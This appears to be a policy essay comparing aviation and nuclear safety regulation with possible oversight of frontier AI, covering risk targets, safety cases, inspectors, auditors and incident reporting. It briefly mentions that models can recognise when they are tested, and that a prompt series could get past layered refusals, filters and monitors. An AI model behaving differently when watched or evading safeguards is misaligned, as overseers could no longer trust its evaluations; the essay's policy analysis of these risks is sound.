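For hardware, aviation avoids a 340,000-year test of the whole system by testing parts and calculating the rest. Showing that a part fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 300 copies of the part could complete in six weeks. The fault tree then combines the parts' failure rates into a much smaller probability for the whole system. The result is reliable only if the tree is accurate.

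### "Adequate protection" from a reactor

The Atomic Energy Act does not define adequate protection. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant provides it if the plant complies with the agency's regulations. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The agency may weigh costs against benefits when it decides whether to require more than adequate protection.

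In 1986 the NRC published a policy statement on how safe reactors should be. Under it, the average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of quick death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. Accidents of all kinds then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first goal allowed a yearly risk of about one in 2 million. These are policy goals, so a plant that misses one does not automatically break the law.

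Deaths outside a plant depend on the weather and how quickly people leave, so the NRC's staff usually work with core damage frequency, the expected number of times a year that a reactor's fuel will overheat enough to be seriously damaged. The NRC's benchmark is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. For a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can escape, the benchmark is one in 100,000. If all 95 or so American power reactors only just met the first benchmark, the country would have one badly damaged core about every 105 years.

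Engineers estimate these frequencies through probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of a plant's parts and the ways failures can combine. They start with an event such as a broken pipe and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps fail one time in 100, that sequence damages the core once in 100,000 years. They repeat this for every sequence they can identify and add up the results. They also estimate how likely operators are to make mistakes, which the FAA does not do.

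The physicist Norman Rasmussen led the first full study of this kind for the government and finished it in 1975. A review panel found that the study had understated the uncertainty in its results, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most. A small leak and human error both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979.

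Rasmussen's overall probability was therefore much less useful than his account of where the danger lay. An AI agency could likewise benefit from asking developers to list and rank the paths to a catastrophe, even if nobody could credibly estimate the total risk.

Operating experience cannot show whether the total is right for reactors either. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and had one accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. The benchmark rate implies an average of half an accident in that time, but one accident is also consistent with a rate several times higher.

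In addition to the calculation, the NRC therefore requires defence in depth, meaning several barriers that each protect the public if the others fail. Metal tubes surround the fuel, a thick steel vessel surrounds the core, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Defence in depth also includes emergency plans for people nearby. In the accident at Three Mile Island, the vessel and the containment building held.

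### Why these numbers do not work for AI models

A model is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because an AI company can run thousands of copies of it at once. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system. If the company counts failures per question, it can ask 3 billion test questions to show a failure rate below one in a billion. At one cent a question, this would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford.

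But one in a billion is a weak standard for a popular model. If a service answered a billion questions a day, it could give one catastrophic answer every day and still meet the standard. To show that it would give fewer than one such answer in ten years, the company would need about 11 trillion test questions, equal to 30 years of traffic, at a cost of about $110 billion. The company would also need a way to judge every answer. If an automatic judge caught only half of the dangerous ones, the company would need twice as many questions.

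Deliberate misuse is a harder problem, because the formula assumes that the test questions resemble the questions people will ask. Suppose one unusual series of prompts gets past a model's safeguards, and ordinary users would stumble on it once in a trillion conversations. A test with 3 billion ordinary questions would almost certainly miss it. But someone who wanted to build a weapon might find it after weeks of searching, share it with others, and then get past the safeguards almost every time.

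The FAA's and the NRC's numerical safety targets don't cover deliberate attacks. The FAA's guide requires manufacturers to consider events such as lightning and bird strikes, but excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". The NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. So aviation and nuclear power have no numerical target that an AI agency could copy for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

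AI companies also cannot fill the gap by combining the failure rates of parts, as aircraft engineers do, because the numbers inside a model do not have individual failure rates. A company could still draw a fault tree for the whole service, in which a dangerous answer gets out only if the model fails to refuse, a filter fails to block the answer and a monitor fails to detect it. If these failures were independent and had probabilities of 1/100, 1/100 and 1/10, one dangerous request in 100,000 would succeed.

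The model and the filter would probably not fail independently, because a user who disguises a request well enough to fool the model may fool the filter too. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to running several separately written programs as backups for each other. Nobody can run enough tests to show that such programs fail independently at the required level. Several layers of protection are still better than one, but an AI agency should not trust a tiny failure probability calculated by multiplying the failure probabilities of the layers. Running extra copies of the same model would help even less, since they could all make the same mistake.

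### What AI tests could measure in 2026

Developers often measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. By late 2026 the leading models scored close to the maximum on many benchmarks that had been hard in 2025, so those benchmarks could no longer show whether the next model was more capable. This matters for safety because low scores were often the best evidence that a model was harmless. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing a virus is unlikely to help much with a biological weapon. Once a model answers all of them, the agency loses that evidence of safety but still does not know whether the model is dangerous.

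Many terms in AI proposals also lack an agreed test. Anthropic's legislative framework uses the phrases "materially more capable" and "significant catastrophic risk", but two competent evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether either applied. Applying the FAA's severity categories also takes judgement, but manufacturers can refer to decades of earlier decisions.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty when applying its own voluntary policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

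Tests can still support modest claims. If a particular kind of attack fails about 3,000 times in a row, that would show it succeeds less than once in 1,000 tries, as long as the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* similarly argues that testing conventional software can set an upper limit on its rate of unsafe failures, though not one low enough for systems like those on aircraft.

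### Standards that do not need a probability

One alternative to a probability is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stricter requirements begin. A developer can test whether a model can do something dangerous without predicting how many people will ask it to. The main weakness is that testers may miss some of what a model can do, so an AI agency should set the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. Similarly, when a manufacturer cannot confirm an important assumption in a safety analysis, the FAA expects it to build extra caution into the analysis or the design.

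An AI agency can use a threshold to decide when a model needs strong safeguards, but it needs another way to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. The NRC's security rules offer one. The NRC cannot estimate how likely an attack on a plant is, so it describes the attackers that the plant's guards must be able to defeat, including their weapons and possible help from an insider. It then stages a mock attack at each plant at least once every three years.

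An AI agency could describe an attacker too. For example, it could require that a model give no useful help with a biological weapon to five skilled people who have three months, $100,000 and an ordinary customer account. Developers would then have a definite test to pass. Passing it would not show that the model was safe from a larger team or a method invented the following year, so the agency would have to keep updating the description. The best testers would also have to be at least as inventive as the attackers they imitate.

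A developer could combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case starts with a main claim, for example that a model will not give its customers meaningful help with biological weapons. The developer breaks this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The developer might argue that the model lacks some essential knowledge, that its safeguards withstood the attackers described above, and that the company would notice a successful attack in time to stop it. A reviewer can then see which claims rest on tests and which rest on assumptions.

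This flexibility suits AI because a developer can use a new safety method without waiting for the agency to write a rule about it. But a safety case can become paperwork that supports a conclusion everyone has already reached. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved, and that people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

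*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes a wider version of this problem. Expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are extremely improbable are "so often wrong", and not only because of dishonesty or regulatory capture. An AI agency should therefore look for flaws in every safety case, and have some reviewers look only for reasons to reject it.

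How detailed the agency's rules should be depends partly on how much it knows. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mainly with broad principles, such as that frontier models should be safe and secure, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to satisfy a rule's wording rather than its purpose. Until specific rules are in place, regulators and outside experts would closely oversee how developers apply the principles.

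Two of the assumptions behind Schuett and colleagues' recommendation are in tension. The first is that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and the second is that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The second is plausible, since it is often easier to find a flaw in a plan than to write a better one. But an agency with too little expertise would do both jobs badly, and a broad principle would then leave the company to decide what was safe. They recognise this danger and want governments to build up regulators' expertise urgently.

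When the evidence is this uncertain, many decisions will depend on who bears the burden of proof. The FAA and the NRC put it on the applicant, who gets no approval if the evidence is inconclusive. If an AI agency had to prove that a model was dangerous before blocking it, a model like Claude Opus 4 could go on sale without extra safeguards because nobody had shown that it crossed the threshold.

Putting the burden of proof on developers is reasonable, because they know the most about their models and profit from selling them. But the agency must set a standard they can meet. If it demanded proof that the probability of a catastrophe was below one in a billion, no developer could comply, and the standard would amount to a ban. The agency should publish in advance which risk thresholds it will apply, which attackers developers must defend against, and what kinds of evidence it will accept.

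### Part 53 and the danger of writing rules around one design

Almost every American power reactor is a light-water reactor, which means that ordinary water cools its core. The NRC (2026) acknowledges that it developed its existing licensing requirements mainly for these reactors. For example, the long hearings on emergency cooling in the early 1970s ended in a rule that the metal tubes around the fuel must not get hotter than 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in an accident. The rule gives light-water reactors a clear standard that can be checked, but some new designs dissolve the fuel in molten salt and have no such tubes. Core damage frequency is also hard to apply to these designs, because fuel that is already liquid cannot melt.

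A company with an unusual design could ask the NRC for exemptions from rules that didn't fit it, but this took time and left the company unsure what it would have to prove. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would work for any type of reactor, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Those rules, called Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026.

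Part 53 concentrates on results, so a company can use its own risk analysis to work out many of the safety features its plant needs instead of following requirements written for a different reactor design. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than Parts 50 and 52, which remain available. NRC officials expect Part 53 to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). It will be hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from Part 53, because the NRC adopted it during the current overhaul of its regulations, which K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls a "wholesale revision."

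AI rules could go out of date much faster. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Regulators could easily check compliance, but the rule would tie every developer to one method even after someone found a safer one. If Congress took seven years to replace it, developers would have produced dozens of generations of models in that time.

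But Congress could not solve the problem by copying Part 53. The NRC can let a company choose its own design because the company can estimate the risk of that design and compare it with a goal. An AI developer has no equivalent estimate, so a law that required only acceptable results would leave the agency with nothing definite to check.

The FAA's approach would suit AI better. Its binding rule describes the required result in general terms, while its guide gives the numbers and accepted methods, and manufacturers can propose other methods. Congress could likewise require developers to prevent specific catastrophes and to bear the burden of proof. The agency could then publish the current tests, thresholds and descriptions of attackers in guidance, and replace a benchmark as soon as models saturated it, without waiting for a new law.

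## Choosing who inspects: agency staff, company employees or outside auditors

The FAA delegates much of the work of checking whether companies meet its safety standards to those companies' own employees, while the NRC stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants. Several recent plans for overseeing AI would use private auditors. How well each arrangement works depends largely on what the inspectors can see, whether they understand it, and who can dismiss them.

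### Why the FAA relies on company employees

In 1927, before the FAA existed, the Commerce Department picked 57 private doctors to examine pilots. Later regulators let engineers employed by aircraft manufacturers decide whether parts of a design met the rules. The FAA calls people who do this work designees, and it can overrule their findings or withdraw their authority.

Delegation saves the agency a great deal of money. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The FAA spent about that much money on all its safety oversight and certification in 2026. Delegation also lets the agency use specialists it could not easily hire, since the people who know most about a new wing or engine usually work for the company that designed it.

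The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that designees did about 90 percent of the FAA's certification work. That figure includes routine tasks such as pilots' medical examinations, so it does not measure companies' share of the important decisions about aircraft designs.

The FAA used to choose individual engineers at a manufacturer as its designees and deal with them directly. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, under which Boeing chose and managed the designees and the FAA supervised their unit as a whole. By the late 2010s the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45. Boeing's managers decided the designees' pay and promotions.

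### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient airliner from Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

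At first, MCAS could activate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when one sensor showed the nose at a steep angle to the oncoming air and another measured strong acceleration. It could tilt the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS in March 2016 to work at low speeds too. The new version could tilt the tail by 2.5 degrees, no longer needed the acceleration reading, and could activate repeatedly.

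The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. That same month, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training officials to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

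In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. Investigators for the House transportation committee found that several of Boeing's designees knew about the session, but found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. The investigators also found that in 2013 a designee had agreed with a plan to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because regulators might demand more certification work and training for a new function.

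The FAA delegated more of the project as it went on, from 28 of the 87 certification plans at the start to 79 of 91 by November 2016. These plans set out how Boeing would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules. A panel of aviation authorities from ten countries and regions reported in 2019 that the FAA had at first kept the safety assessments related to MCAS and later handed them to Boeing. The panel thought the agency knew something about MCAS, but found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments, which made the system's full effect hard to see.

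The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian crew had cut power to the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing instructed, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand.

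### What investigators and Congress concluded

In their final report, published in September 2020, the House committee's majority staff blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In some cases, FAA managers had overruled the agency's engineers after Boeing objected to the engineers' demands. The report also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 percent of the designees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

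An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary had been less critical that January, judging that delegation was effective and should continue with some improvements. Flying had become much safer during the decades in which the FAA used designees, so the crashes are weak evidence against delegation in general. They are stronger evidence against the way the FAA chose what to delegate, because the agency relied on Boeing to identify the dangerous systems, and Boeing had underrated the danger of MCAS.

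The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots. The agency must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical features of an airliner. The FAA also approves each new member of a company's designee unit, and a supervisor who interferes with a designee's work can face a fine.

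These changes did not make designees independent of their employer. An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about salaries and who would be laid off first.

The FAA has since returned some work to Boeing. After the crashes, the agency took over final inspections of new 737 MAXs and issued their airworthiness certificates itself, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025, less than two years after a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight, the FAA let Boeing issue some of these certificates again. Boeing and the FAA would issue them in alternate weeks, which the FAA said would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. This work is sensible to delegate because an inspector can compare a finished aircraft with a design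 that the FAA has already approved.

AI developers hold even more of the relevant expertise than Boeing did. FAA engineers had studied airliners for decades, whereas a developer's staff may be the only people who have used an unreleased model. An AI agency could let the developer's staff run tests and collect evidence. But it should decide for itself which risks are serious before it delegates anything, or a developer that underestimated a new ability could be left to review its own mistake. Developers would also need to tell the agency promptly about changes made after its first review, since a model can gain abilities late in training.

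### Inspectors who work at the plant

NRC inspectors originally worked from regional offices and visited each plant occasionally, so they saw little of its daily operation and spent much of their time on records. The agency approved a resident inspector programme in 1977 and posted the first inspectors in 1978. After Three Mile Island, it expanded the programme to put at least two inspectors at every plant site.

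Federal regulations require the plant's owner to give the inspectors an office and "unfettered access", equivalent to that of a regular employee. The owner must also make sure nobody warns the staff that an inspector is coming. Resident inspectors visit the control room, watch tests and repairs, and read the plant's internal reports of problems. Specialists from the regional offices come to examine subjects such as radiation protection or the condition of pipes.

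The NRC pays the inspectors, and only the NRC can dismiss or promote them. Its ethics rules forbid them to own shares in the companies it regulates. An inspector who spends years at the same plant may still come to see problems as its managers do, so the agency normally moves each inspector to another site within seven years. But the replacement then has to learn a complicated plant from the beginning.

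### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing cracked nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a hole in the lid about the size of a pineapple. Boric acid, which the plant used in its cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling system to prevent a meltdown.

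The leak had left signs for years. Rust particles clogged the filters on radiation monitors so quickly that workers changed them every day or two instead of monthly. Boric acid built up on the equipment that cooled the air around the reactor. In 2000, workers photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the problem. The NRC's inspectors had information about the deposits and the clogged equipment but did not recognise what it meant, partly because the agency had not trained them well in this kind of corrosion. The NRC also considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so it had little reason to look harder.

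The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, made the problem harder to find. In a 2006 settlement, it acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid. False records can mislead even inspectors with unfettered access, particularly about a part of the plant that radiation makes difficult to visit.

The NRC also missed a chance to find the hole sooner. In autumn 2001, after other plants reported cracked nozzles, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a planned shutdown at the end of March, and the two sides compromised on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the cost to the company had influenced the agency, and that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman at the time,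 defended the decision.

FirstEnergy could not fire any of these officials, and the inspectors could go almost anywhere in the plant. Even so, the inspectors failed to recognise the corrosion, and their managers failed to act on incomplete evidence. An AI agency could easily repeat both failures. Its examiners might see a strange test result without recognising it as a sign of a new ability, and its leaders might hesitate to delay a valuable product over a suspicion.

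### Examiners inside AI companies

*Certified Safe* would give its agency full access to a finished model. Some newer plans would put officials inside the company while it builds the model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document from November, calls for teams of federal examiners at the companies developing the most advanced models. It takes the idea from the oversight of nuclear plants and large banks, and also cites the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether each model's safeguards matched its risk. They would deal only with national security, leaving content moderation and business decisions to the company.

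The framework would also give technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI, and the safeguards each level requires, for examiners to use. This would help with failures like the one at Davis-Besse, since examiners would know better what to look for. But the framework does not specify how long an examiner could stay at one company, or whether an examiner who found a serious danger could stop a release.

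The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, is clearer about that power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use would close a gap in the Anthropic and OpenAI proposals. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, a leading developer could update its flagship model six to nine times at the pace of autumn 2026.

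The number of examiners should not be a serious obstacle. The NRC needs more than 100 resident inspectors to put two at each plant site. An AI agency could put ten at each of the five largest developers with half as many people, plus specialists to support them. Finding people with the right skills would be harder, because the developers would want to hire them at much higher salaries.

A resident inspector can learn a lot by walking around a nuclear plant, but most of what matters at an AI company happens on computers. Examiners would need to read training logs, unpublished test results and records of how employees and automated systems were using an unreleased model. The NRC's rule of equal access is a good starting point because it would cover the internal tools and documents that the company's own researchers use. Examiners should also be able to run their own tests rather than rely on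 results selected by the company.

Rotation would be awkward with only a few developers. An examiner who left one company would probably move to a direct competitor, knowing the first company's secrets. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, but developers would still worry about accidental leaks. The agency could have examiners spend a year in its own laboratory between companies, which would also help them keep up with new testing methods.

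Bank supervision shows how quickly inspectors can start to defer to a company. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. One employee told Beim's team about seeing capture "set in" within three weeks on the job. One person's impression does not show how common the problem was, but it suggests that a seven-year limit on postings would not be enough. A second team could also visit without warning and repeat some of the examiners' work.

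### Private auditors and regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed that the government set the safety results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking safety, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to maintain standards. The private option in Amodei's proposal is a market of this kind.

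Private evaluators could pay higher salaries than a government agency and update their methods faster, but they depend on the companies they judge for business. If a developer can choose its regulator, it may prefer a lenient one, which gives regulators a reason to become lenient. Clark and Hadfield rely on government supervision to prevent this. The government would then need enough expertise to notice when a private regulator was doing poor work, but a shortage of that expertise is one of the main reasons for using private regulators.

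The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would create something close to a regulatory market. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes a Commerce Department official who would license "independent verification organizations". Each of the largest developers would have to retain one for continuing assessments of its safety practices. Violating the bill's reporting rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from the same office, defines an assessment as covering the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and response to the risks it detects.

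The July bill's requirements depended on a developer's size, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A company with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an independent audit every year. The continuing assessments would apply to the roughly five companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

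Verifiers would have so few customers that losing one could mean losing a fifth of the market. Even an honest verifier might soften its language to avoid that. The agency would reduce this danger by assigning verifiers to developers and barring developers from replacing them without its consent.

An experiment in India supports this approach. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat, where the law required outside audits of pollution. Plants usually hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit,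 and the plants began to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. Its auditors also had a definite quantity to measure, whereas an AI auditor may have to judge whether a safety case is convincing. A second auditor could honestly disagree with that judgment, which would make dishonesty harder to detect.

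OpenAI's plan for outside audits depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, therefore wants government examiners to do the inspections first, with accredited private verifiers helping later, "only when a robust market that can resist capture exists". This order seems sensible, because examiners who had done inspections themselves would be better able to judge the private firms that applied to do them. But it would delay the use of private expertise, and the agency might never admit that the market was ready.

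Congress would also have to define what it meant by an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period at the lowest to continuous checking at the highest, designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. If a law required only "an independent audit", the public could expect the highest level when the company had bought the lowest.

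### The White House Accord

Six companies have already agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI), which President Donald Trump published on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the accord's commitments as voluntary. They cover internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

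The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced some in early December, after its AI task force met with the companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The commitments apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a group of its own staff to keep watch on the safety of its models |
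| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safety controls it plans, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have standards to audit. Those standards are internal, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own rules without judging whether they were strict enough. Stan notes that the accord also sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

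Outside auditors hired by AI companies have little protection for their independence. Each company chooses its own auditor, and no law prevents it from picking a lenient firm or replacing a critical one. The auditors may be highly skilled, and companies that want the public's trust have some reason to choose respected ones. But the company also decides how much access to give, so it could limit what the auditor examines if it expects a bad report.

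Two weeks before the accord, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, had asked Senate leaders to make audits of AI models mandatory and independent. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The accord could still be useful practice. If the auditors publish their methods and say what they could not see, Congress will have a better idea of which powers a mandatory system needs.

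### Dividing the work

An AI agency can use different kinds of inspectors for different audits. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024) compared auditing in nine settings from high-risk industries to decide which AI audits the government should do itself. They recommend direct government involvement where the risk is high, the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to verify.

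By that reasoning, the government should take part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under government supervision could run "black-box" tests, in which the tester sees only the model's answers. They could also review company governance and computer security, as many firms already do in other industries.

Stein and colleagues' division of inspection work would suit the four risks in Amodei's proposal. A government team could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, since the test questions and results might be dangerous to share. A private firm could check whether the company had locked its data centre and limited how many employees could copy the weights. The company's staff would still prepare most of the evidence.

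The division is weak because a security audit can also reveal a serious danger. An auditing firm that discovered an easy way to steal a model's weights should have to tell the agency at the same time as its client. The 2020 aviation law helps designees speak directly to the FAA. AI auditors would need a similar right, and protection from losing their contracts if they use it.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this work. That is far fewer than the 10,000 people Elwell thought the FAA would need if it stopped delegating, mainly because so few companies build frontier models. The AI agency should hire many of its own employees before it licenses private auditors or delegates findings to developers. When the FAA delegated the safety assessments for MCAS, it had about one employee in its Boeing office for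 every 33 designees.

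## Acting after approval: incident reports, investigations, grounding and recall

Boeing's designees and the NRC's resident inspectors both missed serious dangers, and an AI agency's examiners will miss some too. The agency then has to learn about those dangers, find their causes and get them fixed everywhere. In aviation, three bodies divide this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, the space agency NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes, and the FAA makes repairs mandatory.

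### How aviation learns from accidents and mistakes

The NTSB cannot write rules, impose fines or ground an aircraft. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, and the Transportation Department must answer any recommendation to the FAA within 90 days. Congress made the board independent of the department in 1975, so its members can fault the FAA without the department's permission.

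The FAA can also reject a recommendation or take years to act on it. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people on board. That December the NTSB recommended finding ways to keep the vapour in fuel tanks from igniting. The FAA did not require airlines to fit equipment for this until 2008.

Investigators need the manufacturer's engineers to help them understand a damaged aircraft, so the board invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to take part, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. By law, nobody suing for damages can use the board's conclusions as evidence, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

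NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United told its own pilots about the incident, but nobody passed the information to TWA's pilots. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the programme in 1976.

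Anyone involved in a flight can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts remove the names before they add the report to a public database. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns about it from another source, but it will not fine the sender or suspend their licence if they reported it within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and had no other violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

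NASA has received about two million reports this way. Because people choose whether to report, the reports cannot show how often a mistake happens. But a few similar reports can reveal a confusing chart or a badly placed switch before anyone dies.

The FAA can make a fix compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. The directive names the aircraft, the inspection or repair they need, and a deadline, after which it is illegal to fly an aircraft that does not comply. In an emergency, the FAA can skip the usual public comments and make the directive effective at once.

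### The door plug lost in January 2024

Some Boeing 737 MAX 9s have a panel called a door plug where other versions have an emergency exit. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened one to repair rivets and did not fill in the required paperwork. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) reports that someone closed the plug the next day, when none of the specialists trained to do so was working, and left out the four bolts that held it in place. Without the paperwork, no inspector knew to check the plug.

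The plug crept upwards on each flight. On 5 January 2024 it flew off an Alaska Airlines aircraft at 14,830 feet, six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 6 January 2024 | The FAA grounds about 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug |
| 24 January 2024 | The FAA approves an inspection procedure, based on data from the first 40 aircraft, and refuses to let Boeing raise production above 38 MAXs a month |
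| 24 June 2025 | The NTSB announces the probable cause |
| September 2025 | The FAA proposes $3.1 million in fines and lets Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again |
| October 2025 | The FAA raises the production limit to 42 a month |

The FAA grounded the aircraft within a day because one accident suggested that other planes might have the same fault. Airlines soon found loose bolts on some of them. The full explanation took 17 months, and the other planes would have kept flying if the FAA had waited for it.

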